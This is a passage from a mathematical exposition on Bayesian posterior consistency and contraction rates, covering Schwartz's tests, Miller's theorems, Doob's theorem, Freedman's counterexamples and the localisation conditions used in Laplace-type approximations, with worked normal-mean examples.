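A uniform law of large numbers rules this out when the parameter set is closed and bounded. Suppose log p(x|θ) is continuous in θ and an integrable function of x bounds its absolute value for all θ. Then, for any tolerance, each θ has a ball around it in which the largest change in log p(X|θ) is on average below that tolerance. Finitely many of these balls cover the set. Applying the ordinary law to log p(X|θ) at their centres and to the largest change within each ball shows that the largest gap between K_n and K over the whole set tends to zero. K is continuous, so if θ0 is the unique optimum, K has a positive minimum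 c outside B, and K_n eventually stays above c/2 there.

Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this argument to prove consistency for decision problems where the assumed family of distributions may be wrong. They also assume that the parameter set is convex and that the prior density lies between two positive constants. Their theorem shows that if several parameters are equally good, the posterior concentrates near the set of those parameters.

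The uniform law can require far more data than necessary. For the coin, K_n(θ) − K(θ) equals the error in the observed share of heads times the difference between the log-odds of θ0 and θ. If θ ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, the log-odds differ by up to 5. At 10,000 tosses the share of heads is typically off by about 0.005, so the largest gap between K_n and K is about 0.024. The smallest excess loss outside B is only 0.0051, so the uniform bound guarantees separation only after several hundred thousand tosses.

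Using convexity is much more efficient. The coin's K_n is a convex function of θ that equals zero at θ0. If such a function reaches α > 0 at some distance from θ0, it stays above α at every greater distance in the same direction. We therefore only need to check K_n at 0.55 and 0.65. At 10,000 tosses, its typical error at those points is only about 0.001, so both values are almost certainly positive. In several dimensions, we check K_n on a small sphere around θ0, which is closed and bounded even if the parameter set is not.

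Some unbounded problems need only a rescaling. For normal data with mean θ, variance 1 and θ0 = 0, K_n(θ) − K(θ) is −θ times the sample mean, which is unbounded over the real line. Fu and Kass divide this difference by θ, leaving minus the sample mean, which tends to zero. The undivided error grows linearly in |θ|, more slowly than the excess loss θ²/2.

### Schwartz's tests

*On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) replaced the pointwise bound on K_n with a condition about hypothesis tests. A test is a rule that uses n observations to accept or reject θ0. A sequence of tests is uniformly consistent against the parameters outside B if the probability of rejecting θ0 tends to zero when θ0 is true, and tends to one uniformly over the parameters outside B when one of them is true. Schwartz's theorem states that if such tests exist and, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the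 parameters within B whose excess loss is below ε, then the posterior mass outside B tends to zero with probability one.

We first construct tests whose error probabilities decrease exponentially with the sample size n. We choose k large enough that a test on k observations has both error probabilities below 1/8. We then split a larger sample into m blocks of k observations, apply the test to each block, and reject θ0 if more than half of these tests reject it. Hoeffding's inequality bounds both error probabilities by exp(−0.28m). Since m grows in proportion to n, they are at most exp(−rn) for some r > 0 and large n.

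The factor exp(−nK_n(θ)) is the likelihood ratio of θ to θ0, so weighting an average under θ0 by it gives an average under θ. The expected value of the outside integral, counting only samples for which the improved test accepts θ0, is therefore at most the prior average, over θ outside B, of the probability that the test accepts θ0 when θ is true. That probability is at most exp(−rn) for every θ outside B. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the test accepts θ0 and the integral exceeds exp(−rn/2) is at most exp(−rn/2).

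These probabilities have a finite sum over n, and so do the probabilities that the test wrongly rejects θ0. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability one each event happens only finitely often, so the outside integral is eventually below exp(−rn/2). Combining this with the lower bound on the evidence, taken at a level below r/2, shows that the posterior mass outside the neighbourhood tends to zero.

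The argument still holds when K_n is near or below zero at some distant parameters, provided that the prior gives those parameters little weight. It requires the model to be correct, because the reweighting step relies on the data coming from the distribution with parameter θ0.

Tests and excess loss are closely related. Kleijn and Zhao (2019), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, show that, if certain moments of the likelihood ratios are finite, a set of distributions can be tested against a neighbourhood of the source exactly when a gap in Kullback-Leibler divergence separates them. The gap must also hold for mixtures of distributions from the set, since a mixture can resemble the source even if none of its components does.

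### Why the prior must charge small excess-loss balls

The lower bound on the evidence requires prior mass at every small level of excess loss. Prior mass at every small distance from θ0 is not enough, as one of Schwartz's examples shows. In that example, the parameter θ lies in [1, 2), and the data are uniform on [0, 1) if θ = 1 and on [0, 2/θ) otherwise. The true parameter is θ0 = 1 and the prior is uniform.

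Every interval around 1 has positive prior probability, but a parameter just above 1 spreads the data over nearly [0, 2). The excess loss for θ > 1 is log(2/θ), which is about 0.69 just above 1 and near zero close to 2. The likelihood of any θ > 1 relative to θ0 is proportional to (θ/2)ⁿ, so the posterior moves towards 2. Its mean is about 1.83 after 10 observations and 1.98 after 100, while the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1 at every n.

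Schwartz notes that the posterior becomes consistent if the prior puts positive probability α on the point θ = 1. The rest of the evidence is then (1 − α) times the integral of (θ/2)ⁿ, about 2(1 − α)/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero while the contribution of θ = 1 stays at α.

Still, the condition is not necessary. In another of Schwartz's examples, θ runs from 0 to 0.5 and θ0 = 0 gives the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. A positive θ reduces the density on [0, θ) to exp(−1/(θ + θ²)). As θ approaches zero, this interval shrinks, but the log-likelihood lost on it grows just as fast, so the excess loss tends to 1. At θ = 0.5 the excess loss is about 0.47. Small excess-loss balls in this model therefore have zero probability under any continuous prior.

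Whether the posterior concentrates at θ0 depends on how much mass the prior has very close to zero. If θ is much smaller than 1/n, a sample of n observations usually has none below θ, so such parameters fit almost as well as θ0. Under a uniform prior, the probability of these parameters falls only like a power of n, while the likelihood at distant parameters falls exponentially, so the posterior is consistent. A prior density that vanishes exponentially fast at zero, such as one proportional to exp(−1/θ), gives these parameters too little mass, and the posterior does not concentrate at θ0.

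Some models cannot satisfy Schwartz's prior condition. If the data lie on an interval of known width but unknown location, any shift of the interval gives zero probability to some observations that can occur, which makes the divergence infinite. Kleijn and Zhao prove consistency in a model of this kind by using larger neighbourhoods and stricter conditions on the model.

### Concentration without a probability model

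Miller's concentration theorems start from a generalised posterior proportional to π(θ) exp(−n f_n(θ)), where f_n is any sequence of functions of θ, treated as non-random. In the standard case f_n is the average negative log-likelihood, so K_n(θ) = f_n(θ) − f_n(θ0).

His Theorem 2 has three conditions:

- f_n(θ) converges to a limit f(θ) at every θ;
- the prior gives positive probability to {θ : f(θ) < f(θ0) + ε} for every ε > 0;
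- outside each of these sets, the lowest value of f_n eventually stays above f(θ0) by some positive amount.

The posterior mass of each of these sets then tends to one. The proof above applies, with Fatou's lemma, for a fixed sequence of functions. For independent data from a correct model, the sets are neighbourhoods of level ε.

Theorem 3 covers neighbourhoods measured by distance. It assumes pointwise convergence and positive prior probability for every ball around θ0, and it offers three sufficient conditions for separation:

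| Version | Requirement on f_n and f |
|---|---|
| Direct | f is continuous at θ0, and outside every ball the lowest value of f_n eventually stays above f(θ0) |
| Compact set | The f_n are equicontinuous on a compact set with θ0 in its interior, f is larger than f(θ0) elsewhere in the set, and f_n stays above f(θ0) outside the set |
| Convex | Each f_n is convex, θ0 is an interior point of a Euclidean parameter set, and either f has its unique minimum at θ0 or its gradient there is zero and its Hessian is positive definite |

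The functions f_n are equicontinuous if a single choice of distance limits the change in all of them at once. Miller proves that each of the other two versions implies the direct one.

The theorems' conditions do not involve data, so they also cover exponents that are not log-likelihoods, such as the log-pseudolikelihood of a Boltzmann machine, a network of d units that each take the value −1 or 1. The exact likelihood contains a sum over 2^d states, which is about 10³⁰ terms for 100 units. The pseudolikelihood avoids this sum because it is the product of each unit's conditional probability given all the others.

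If the model is correct, the expected logarithm of each of these conditional probabilities is largest at θ0, so θ0 minimises f. The conditional probabilities are logistic functions, which makes f_n convex. Miller shows that concentration then follows if f has a critical point and no linear combination of the units is constant. The theorems also cover the Ising model of magnetism, in which the data are the dependent spins of a single lattice. Pointwise convergence there follows from a law of large numbers for stationary, ergodic random fields.

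In exchange for this generality, Miller's separation condition is stricter than Schwartz's tests when the data are independent and the model is correct.

Wrong models can also satisfy the conditions, but they do not always. Miller describes a normal model with unknown mean and known variance, fitted to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The posterior narrows around the sample mean at the usual rate. With variance 1, its standard deviation at 10,000 observations is 0.01. But the sample mean of Cauchy data has the same Cauchy distribution at every n and lies more than 1 from the centre half of the time, so the posterior does not concentrate at any fixed point. K_n has no finite limit, so the first condition fails. Replacing the log-likelihood with a suitable convex function of the sample median restores concentration, because the median converges.

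### A failure of separation

The function θ²/(1 + θ⁴), whose lowest value recurs at infinity, defeated Laplace's formula. A statistical model can have the same defect. Let the data be normal with variance 1 and mean

μ(θ) = θ/(1 + θ²)

and let θ0 = 0 and the prior be the standard Cauchy distribution. The excess loss is K(θ) = ½ μ(θ)². It is zero only at θ = 0, so θ0 is the unique optimum, and every excess-loss ball has positive prior probability.

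Replacing θ by 1/θ leaves μ unchanged, because (1/θ)/(1 + 1/θ²) = θ/(θ² + 1). The likelihood is therefore the same at θ and 1/θ for every sample. The Cauchy prior is also unchanged, so, as in the Laplace example, exactly half of the posterior mass lies at |θ| > 1 at every n.

Separation fails because K(θ) is about 1/(2θ²) for large |θ|, which tends to zero. With n observations, parameters with |θ| > √n are almost indistinguishable from zero, and the prior gives them the same probability, about 0.64/√n, as the interval from −1/√n to 1/√n. The distant half of the posterior moves out to infinity instead of collecting at a particular wrong value. Schwartz's tests do not exist either, since the probability of rejecting θ0 is almost the same under a very large θ as under θ0.

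Miller's Theorem 2 still applies. The mean μ(θ) is at most ½ in absolute value, so K_n converges to K uniformly, and the posterior mass of {θ : K(θ) < ε} tends to one. But this set contains all θ with very large |θ| as well as those with small |θ|. The posterior is consistent for the distribution of the data but not for the parameter.

A standard normal prior removes the problem. The table gives the posterior mass at |θ| > 1 for samples whose mean is exactly zero.

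| n | Cauchy prior | Normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁴¹ |

We can split the region outside the neighbourhood at |θ| = n^(1/4). Beyond this point, the normal prior has mass at most exp(−√n/2). For |θ| between 1 and n^(1/4), the excess loss is at least about 1/(2√n), so the likelihood ratio is at most about exp(−√n/2). Both bounds become negligible relative to the evidence, which falls only like 1/√n. By exact calculation, the posterior mass outside the neighbourhood decays at close to exp(−√n), much slower than the usual exp(−cn).

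The separation premise also fails for the normal prior, because changing the prior did not change K_n. The proof still works because the poorly separated parameters have very little prior mass. Theorems for infinite-dimensional models likewise rely on discarding a part of the model with exponentially small prior probability.

### Doob's theorem and the counterexamples

Doob's theorem requires neither premise. For every prior, it establishes consistency outside a set of prior probability zero, assuming only that the parameter and sample spaces satisfy mild technical conditions and that different parameters give different distributions.

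The proof treats θ as random, with the prior as its distribution. The posterior mean of θ, or of any bounded function of θ, is then a conditional expectation given the first n observations. As n grows, these expectations form a martingale and converge to the expectation given the entire infinite sequence. This sequence determines the distribution that generated the data, because the share of observations falling in any set converges to the set's probability. That distribution in turn determines θ, so the limit is the true value of θ or of the function. This holds with probability one when θ is drawn from the prior, and therefore for every θ outside a set of prior probability zero.

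*Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* interprets the theorem as making a Bayesian subjectively certain of reaching the truth. That certainty does not guarantee consistency at every θ0. For example, a prior for the coin that is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies the theorem but is inconsistent at every θ0 outside that interval.

Even if the prior covers the whole line, the posterior can concentrate at the wrong value for uncountably many true parameters. Schwartz considers normal data with variance 1 and mean θ, except that the mean is 1 − θ if θ belongs to the Cantor set, an uncountable subset of [0, 1] with total length zero. A normal prior gives the Cantor set probability zero, so the exception does not affect the posterior, which concentrates at 1 − θ0 instead of θ0 whenever the true parameter θ0 is in the set.

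The exceptions are harder to dismiss in infinite-dimensional models. David Freedman proved in 1963 that the posterior behaves well for independent observations with finitely many possible values. For observations that can be any whole number, he constructed a prior whose posterior is consistent only on a set of the first category, a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The posterior is therefore inconsistent at most data-generating distributions in this topological sense, although the prior assigns them probability zero.

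In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found inconsistency in a more practical problem, estimating a location when the distribution of the errors is also unknown. Their prior gave positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the true distribution. Such a neighbourhood contains the distributions that give nearly the same averages as the true one for finitely many bounded continuous functions.

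Freedman's counterexamples show that positive prior mass on every weak neighbourhood of the true distribution is not enough for the posterior to concentrate there. They do not affect priors that give positive mass to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the true distribution. For these priors, Schwartz's theorem guarantees concentration on weak neighbourhoods, because tests against the complements of weak neighbourhoods always exist. Given this theorem, Kleijn and Zhao consider it unfair that the counterexamples greatly discredited Bayesian methods for nonparametric problems. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest that the examples may put too much emphasis on cases where Bayesian estimation fails.

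For stronger distances, whether tests exist depends on the size of the model. They exist for the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities, if for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the model. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, extends Schwartz's prior condition to dependent data. But a statistician who does not know which distribution generated the data must choose a prior that meets the condition at every plausible distribution, which rules out many otherwise convenient priors in infinite-dimensional models.

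## How fast may the neighbourhood shrink?

Outside a fixed neighbourhood of θ0, the exponent grows in proportion to the sample size. If the neighbourhood is instead the set of parameters with K(θ) ≤ ε_n, where ε_n falls to zero, the exponent just outside it averages only nε_n. This average has to outweigh both the random fluctuations of nK_n(θ) and the small size of the integral over the neighbourhood, which is of order n^(−d/2) in a regular model with d parameters.

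How small ε_n may be depends on how precisely the proof bounds these two quantities. A single bound on the fluctuations for all parameters requires √n ε_n → ∞. If the bound varies with K(θ), nε_n need only exceed a certain multiple of log n. If the proof also uses how much prior mass lies at each level of K(θ), nε_n → ∞ is enough, and this condition cannot be weakened.

The running example is a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, with θ0 = 0 and a uniform prior on [−1, 1]. Here K(θ) = θ²/2 and

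nK_n(θ) = nθ²/2 − √n θ Z

where Z, which is √n times the sample mean, has a standard normal distribution. The first term is the drift and the second is the fluctuation.

### One bound for all parameters: √n ε_n → ∞

In any model we can write nK_n(θ) = nK(θ) − √n η_n(θ), where η_n(θ) is √n times the difference K(θ) − K_n(θ). By the central limit theorem, η_n(θ) is approximately normal at each θ. If the parameter set is closed and bounded and the log-likelihood is smooth enough in θ, the largest value of |η_n(θ)| over the whole set, written ‖η_n‖, also converges to a limiting distribution. It is therefore bounded in probability, which means that some constant, the same for every n, exceeds it with probability as close to one as we like. Wherever K(θ) ≥ ε_n,

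nK_n(θ) ≥ √n (√n ε_n − ‖η_n‖)

If √n ε_n → ∞, the bracket tends to infinity and the outside integral eventually falls below exp(−√n). The inside integral decreases only as a power of n, so the posterior mass outside the neighbourhood vanishes. If √n ε_n equals a constant b, the bracket is negative whenever ‖η_n‖ exceeds b, and the inequality gives no useful bound.

Watanabe proves a stronger statement in Lemma 1 of his 2012 paper. It concerns a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power β before normalising, with β = β0/log n for a constant β0 > 0. For any r with 0 ≤ r < 1/2, the lemma states that

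∫ over K(θ) ≥ n^(−r) of π(θ) exp(−nβK_n(θ)) dθ = o(exp(−√n))

in probability, so the integral is negligible even compared with exp(−√n). To prove it, multiply the integral by exp(√n). Since the prior integrates to one, the product is at most

exp(−β n^(1−r) + √n + β√n ‖η_n‖)

The ratio n^(1−r)/log n eventually exceeds any constant multiple of √n because 1 − r is greater than 1/2. The first term therefore dominates the other two, so the whole expression tends to zero. The lemma gives the same bound when the integrand has an extra factor nK_n(θ), which is at most of order n.

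Tempering multiplies the drift and the fluctuation by the same β, so their ratio does not change. But it makes the target exp(−√n) harder to reach, because it reduces the drift by a factor of log n. With β0 = 1, βn^(1−r) exceeds √n only beyond about 3 × 10¹⁵ observations when r = 0.4, and beyond about 5,500 when r = 1/4. Localisation needs a much weaker bound than exp(−√n), since the inside integral of this tempered posterior is of order (log n/n)^(d/2) in a regular model. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) also uses the requirement √n ε_n → ∞, for models with several equally good distributions.

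The uniform bound uses little of the information available near θ0. The table gives the numbers for the normal mean at n = 10,000 and Z = 1.

| θ | Drift nK(θ) | Actual fluctuation | Uniform bound on the fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.14 | 98 | 14 | 100 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |

The drift exceeds the actual fluctuation from θ = 0.02 onwards, but it exceeds the uniform bound of 100 only from about θ = 0.14. That bound is the size of the fluctuation at θ = 1, the far end of the parameter set, and the proof uses it for every θ.

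### A bound that varies with K: nε_n above a multiple of log n

The fluctuation is smaller near θ0 because the log ratio log(p(X|θ0)/p(X|θ)) varies less there. With one parameter and Δ = θ − θ0, the log ratio is approximately −Δ s(X), where s is the score. Its variance is about Δ² I(θ0), which is 2K(θ) if the model is correct. The fluctuation of the sum over n observations has a standard deviation of about √(2nK(θ)).

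Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, makes this uniform in θ by dividing K − K_n by √K. Let ψ be √n times the largest value of |K(θ) − K_n(θ)|/√K(θ) over all θ with K(θ) > 0. Assuming that the model contains the source, that the parameter set is closed and bounded, and that the log ratio is analytic in θ, he shows that the average of ψ⁶ is bounded as n grows, so ψ is bounded in probability. In the normal example, ψ = √2 |Z|.

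By definition, the fluctuation of nK_n(θ) is at most ψ√(nK(θ)). A product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so

½ (nK(θ) − ψ²) ≤ nK_n(θ) ≤ ½ (3nK(θ) + ψ²)

The left inequality bounds the outside integral from above by exp(−½nε_n + ½ψ²). The right inequality bounds the inside integral from below by exp(−½ψ²) times the integral of π(θ) exp(−(3/2)nK(θ)) over the neighbourhood. In a regular model that integral is at least c₀ n^(−d/2) for some c₀ > 0, as long as nε_n does not tend to zero. Dividing the two bounds gives

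outside / inside ≤ (n^(d/2)/c₀) exp(−½nε_n + ψ²)

Watanabe applies an inequality of this form at a fixed level. If the level ε_n shrinks with n, the right-hand side still vanishes as long as nε_n ≥ c log n for some c > d, because the exponential then decays faster than n^(d/2) grows.

The constant d comes from using half of the drift to offset the fluctuation. For any a between 0 and 1, the fluctuation is also at most a nK(θ) + ψ²/(4a), which leaves (1 − a)nK(θ) of the drift. Choosing a close to zero shows that any c > d/2 is enough.

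The logarithm appears because the proof bounds the outside integral from above as if all the prior mass lay at the edge, where K(θ) = ε_n, and compares that bound with an inside integral of order n^(−d/2). Prior-mass conditions in the wider literature lead to the same level. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a common version, which requires the prior probability of a neighbourhood of size r_n to be at least exp(−nr_n). If we measure size by excess loss, a regular model gives that neighbourhood a probability of order r_n^(d/2), and r_n = (d/2) log n/n satisfies the condition for large n.

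### An earlier logarithmic condition

Crowder (1988), in *Asymptotic Expansions of Posterior Expectations, Distributions and Densities for Stochastic Processes*, a paper in the *Annals of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics*, arrives at a logarithm by a different route. Crowder considers a single parameter, but the data can come from a general stochastic process. The neighbourhood is the interval of radius 1/c_n around the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. Let V_n be minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood at θ̂, which is roughly nI(θ0) for independent observations. For an expansion with M + 1 terms, the main condition is

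limsup c_n² log V_n / V_n < 1/(M + 2)

where "limsup" is the largest value that the sequence keeps returning to. In terms of the radius, the square of 1/c_n must exceed (M + 2) log V_n / V_n.

Crowder's condition comes from extending the Gaussian integral beyond the edge of the interval. The added tail is of order exp(−V_n/(2c_n²)) and must be smaller than the error of the expansion, V_n^(−(M+2)/2). Taking logarithms gives the condition. A separate condition requires the actual log-likelihood outside the interval to lie more than ½(M + 2) log V_n below its maximum.

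With a single term (M = 0), the squared radius must exceed 2 log V_n / V_n, which corresponds to nε_n > log n for independent data. For one parameter, localisation requires only nε_n > c log n with c > 1/2. Crowder's condition is stronger because the integral outside the neighbourhood must be negligible compared with the error, which is smaller by a factor of V_n^(−1/2) than the main term, itself of order V_n^(−1/2). Crowder notes that Philip Dawid used the same rate for independent observations in 1970, though his purpose was to handle models in which the range of the observations depends on the parameter.

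One of Crowder's examples also shows why a fixed neighbourhood may be too wide for the quadratic approximation. Suppose we count the events of a process up to time T, and the expected count is (1 + T)^θ − 1. The second derivative of the log-likelihood at θ is roughly (1 + T)^(θ − θ̂) times its value at θ̂, so it is nearly constant over the neighbourhood only if the radius is much smaller than 1/log(1 + T). For T = 10,000 and θ0 = 1, 1/log(1 + T) is 0.11, while the condition with M = 0 requires a radius above about 0.006. Crowder chooses a radius of 1/(log(1 + T))², or 0.012, which lies between these values.

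### Shells of prior mass: nε_n → ∞

To remove the logarithm, we split the outside region into thin shells of nearly constant excess loss and find the prior mass of each. Let V(t) be the prior probability that K(θ) ≤ t. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example K(w) = w² on [−1, 1], where the set with K ≤ t is an interval of length 2√t. In a regular model with d parameters, the set is approximately an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √t. If the prior density is continuous and positive at θ0, then V(t) ≈ C t^(d/2) for small t and some constant C. The shell between t and t + dt therefore has prior mass of about C (d/2) t^(d/2−1) dt.

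The inequality for nK_n bounds the outside integral by exp(½ψ²) times the sum over shells of exp(−½nt) times their prior mass. The substitution s = nt/2 gives

outside ≤ exp(½ψ²) C (d/2) (2/n)^(d/2) Γ(d/2, nε_n/2)

up to two negligible corrections, one for shells at a fixed distance from θ0, which contribute an exponentially small amount, and one for the approximation of V(t). Here Γ(a, x) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of s^(a−1) e^(−s) from x to infinity. The same calculation with 3nt/2 in place of nt/2 bounds the inside integral from below. The factors C and n^(−d/2) cancel, which leaves

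outside / inside ≤ 3^(d/2) exp(ψ²) Γ(d/2, nε_n/2) / γ(d/2, 3nε_n/2)

where γ(a, x) is the same integral from 0 to x. The bound depends on n only through nε_n, apart from the random factor exp(ψ²), which is bounded in probability. It tends to zero whenever nε_n → ∞, however slowly.

The logarithmic argument applied the exponential factor exp(−½nε_n) to the whole outside region. The shells closest to the edge have a factor of about that size, but their prior mass is only of order ε_n^(d/2). In the normal example with nε_n = 20 and Z = 1, the bound without shells is about 0.033 at n = 10,000 and a useless 3.3 at n = 10⁸. With shells, the bound is 0.0001 at both sample sizes.

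Watanabe's 2012 paper also integrates over level sets, substituting t/(nβ) for the excess loss, to find the size of the inside integral for models that need not be regular. Shells can be used with hypothesis tests instead of bounds on K_n. *Privacy Guarantees in Posterior Sampling under Contamination* (2024) proves a contraction rate by splitting the outside region into countably many shells of equal width and using a test whose errors can be controlled on each one. According to *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2017), Kleijn and van der Vaart used tests in 2012 to prove the rate 1/√n for misspecified models.

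### Bounds at a given sample size

Several finite-sample results contain no log n either. They measure distance from the centre in units that adapt to the information in the data, so in the normal example a standardised radius of 3 means three posterior standard deviations. Spokoiny (2013), in *Bernstein - von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension*, considers a model with p parameters that may be wrong. Under smoothness and moment conditions, if r₀² exceeds a constant multiple of p + x, the posterior mass outside the standardised radius r₀ is at most e^(−x) with probability at least 1 − 5e^(−x). If p and x are fixed, the standardised radius does not need to grow with n. A log n term is needed only if we want the outside mass to fall like a power of n. For example, a bound of 1/n requires x = log n.

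*A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (2025) bounds the outside integral, relative to a full Gaussian integral, by

⅓ exp(−p/2) exp(−⅓(r − 3√p)²)

where r is again a standardised radius and p measures the dimension. The paper pairs this with a lower bound for the inside integral, in the same way as the localisation argument. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) treats concave log-likelihoods raised to a power α between 0 and 1, and its Laplace bound requires a standardised radius of at least 6√(d/α). An upper limit accompanies it, because the curvature of the log-likelihood may change by at most half, in relative terms, within that radius.

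The factor 1/√α appears because tempering widens the posterior. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026), the natural scale is 1/√(αn). For Watanabe's power α = 1/log n, this is √(log n/n), or 0.03 at n = 10,000, about three times the ordinary scale of 1/√n = 0.01.

### Why nε_n → ∞ is the best possible

Suppose nε_n stays at a constant b, the model is regular and correct, and the maximum-likelihood estimate falls at θ0. For large n, nK_n is then close to nK over the region that matters, and the share of the posterior outside the neighbourhood tends to Γ(d/2, b)/Γ(d/2), where Γ(d/2) is the complete integral from zero to infinity. This limit is positive for every b. For the normal mean, b = 4.5 gives an interval of radius 3/√n around the sample mean, which leaves out 0.27 per cent of the posterior mass at every large n. With ten parameters and the same b, the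 share outside is 53 per cent.

A radius much smaller than 1/√n is worse still. Castillo calls a sequence of radii a lower bound for the contraction rate if the posterior mass within those radii tends to zero. In Castillo's example, the posterior is normal with variance of order 1/n, and the mass in any ball of radius o(1/√n) tends to zero.

### From levels to radii

In a regular model ε is about ½ I(θ0) δ² for one parameter, so each requirement on the level becomes a requirement on the radius δ_n:

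- √n ε_n → ∞ becomes δ_n ≫ n^(−1/4).
- nε_n > c log n with c > d/2 becomes δ_n > √(2c log n/(n I(θ0))).
- nε_n → ∞ becomes δ_n ≫ n^(−1/2).

The table applies each requirement to the normal mean at one specific level. The values for posterior mass outside the neighbourhood are for a sample mean of zero.

| Requirement | Level chosen | Radius at n = 10,000 | In standard deviations | Posterior mass outside | Radius at n = 10⁶ |
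|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n ε_n → ∞ | n^(−0.4) | 0.22 | 22 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹¹ | 0.089 |
| nε_n > c log n | log n/n | 0.043 | 4.3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0053 |
| nε_n → ∞ | 4.5/n | 0.03 | 3 | 0.0027 | 0.003 |

The level 4.5/n is a borderline case, since nε_n stays at 4.5 and the mass outside the neighbourhood stays at 0.0027. Replacing 4.5 with any sequence that tends to infinity makes this mass vanish. The logarithmic level in the table is the smallest that Crowder's condition allows for M = 0, up to an arbitrarily small margin.

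The radius √(2 log n/n) is below Laplace's upper limit of n^(−1/3) from about n = 5,000 onwards. The uniform bound gives a radius above n^(−1/4), which exceeds that limit at every n > 1. Its neighbourhood is therefore always too wide for the cubic remainder in Laplace's proof to be negligible, even though it contains almost all of the posterior mass.

### Coarse first, then fine

The usual cure is to localise twice. The coarse stage uses the uniform bound to discard all parameters with K(θ) ≥ n^(−r) for some r < 1/2. The remaining set is wide, but its radius, of order n^(−r/2), tends to zero. In a regular model the second derivative of K_n therefore comes close to the curvature of K at θ0 throughout the set, which we can use to bound K_n from below. For one parameter and a correct model, once the two curvatures differ by less than half,

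nK_n(θ) − nK_n(θ̂) ≥ ¼ n I(θ0) (θ − θ̂)²

The fine stage integrates this inequality over the part of the coarse set that lies farther than M_n/√n from θ̂. With w = √n (θ − θ̂), the result is at most a constant times

n^(−1/2) ∫ over |w| > M_n of exp(−¼ I(θ0) w²) dw

The inside integral is also of order n^(−1/2), so the ratio vanishes for every M_n → ∞. We can then choose any radius inside Laplace's window, such as n^(−2/5), and apply the quadratic approximation within that radius.

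This works because a relative error in the curvature is harmless at the fine stage. The cubic remainder nMδ_n³/6, where M now bounds the third derivative, need not be small on the coarse set, because we only need a lower bound on the loss there. At n = 10,000 and r = 0.4, the drift at the edge of the coarse interval is 251 and the remainder bound is about 19M. For moderate M, a remainder of that size would cancel only a small part of the drift, though it would be too large for a pointwise normal approximation.

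Watanabe follows this order when he proves that his criterion agrees with the Bayesian information criterion in regular models. He applies Lemma 1 with r = 1/4, then expands K_n around θ̂ and shows that its second derivatives converge to those of K. At n = 10,000 the level n^(−1/4) is 0.1, which gives a radius of 0.45 in the normal example, so the coarse stage removes only the most distant parameters.

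Spokoiny also works in two steps. The first uses conditions on the average log-likelihood and exponential bounds on its fluctuations to confine the posterior to an ellipse around θ0. The second uses a quadratic approximation inside that ellipse.

In recent proofs the coarse stage often uses the logarithmic radius, which already lies in Laplace's window. *Bayesian change-plane regression* (2026) studies regression models whose coefficients change across an unknown plane. The proof first shows that the posterior concentrates on a ball of radius proportional to √(log n/n), and that the log-likelihood is uniformly close to a quadratic there. A Laplace approximation then shows that the posterior converges to a normal distribution in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. Since the limiting normal distribution has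 vanishing mass beyond M_n/√n, the posterior does too. The paper calls this last step, which removes the logarithm needed at the start of the proof, a "rate upgrade".

### Centring at θ0 or at the maximum-likelihood estimate

Watanabe centres the neighbourhoods at θ0, and Crowder centres them at θ̂. In a regular model these centres are a distance of order 1/√n apart. The ball of radius δ_n around θ̂ contains the ball of radius δ_n − |θ̂ − θ0| around θ0 and lies within the ball of radius δ_n + |θ̂ − θ0| around θ0. Each of the three requirements implies √n δ_n → ∞, so |θ̂ − θ0| becomes negligible relative to δ_n. Spokoiny allows any efficient estimate as the centre, including θ̂.

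The choice of reference point in the exponent is also harmless. Dividing the likelihood by its value at θ̂ instead of at θ0 replaces nK_n(θ) with nK_n(θ) − nK_n(θ̂). This multiplies the outside and inside integrals by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The factor remains in bounds on the separate integrals, where it is exp(−nK_n(θ̂)). Watanabe notes that the exponent −nK_n(θ̂) is of constant order and averages about d/2 in a regular, correct model. In the normal example, this exponent equals Z²/2.

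The centre matters when the radius is a fixed multiple of 1/√n. Suppose n = 10,000 and the sample mean is 0.02, two standard deviations from θ0 = 0. An interval of radius 0.03 around the sample mean leaves out 0.27 per cent of the posterior mass, but one of the same radius around θ0 leaves out 16 per cent. With a radius of 0.1, both intervals leave out less than 10⁻¹⁴.

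## What sets the rate in models with infinitely many parameters?

In a regular model with d parameters and n observations, the peak of the likelihood covers a fraction of the prior mass of order n^(−d/2). This factor has no counterpart when the unknown is a function or probability density that no finite list of parameters describes. Laplace's formula measures the volume of the peak, but an infinite-dimensional space has no uniform measure of volume. The formula also expands the log-likelihood around the maximum-likelihood estimate, which may not exist. For example, among all densities on [0, 1], we can make the likelihood as large as we like by placing ever narrower spikes on the observations.

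Prior mass near the truth also falls much faster as the radius shrinks than it does with finitely many parameters. With d parameters, a ball of radius δ has prior mass of order δ^d. For the Dirichlet process, a common prior on probability distributions, Ghosal and colleagues bound the mass of a ball from below by a multiple of exp(−c (1/δ) log(1/δ)). At δ = 0.01 and c = 1, this exponential is 10⁻²⁰⁰, while δ^d is 10⁻²⁰ for ten parameters.

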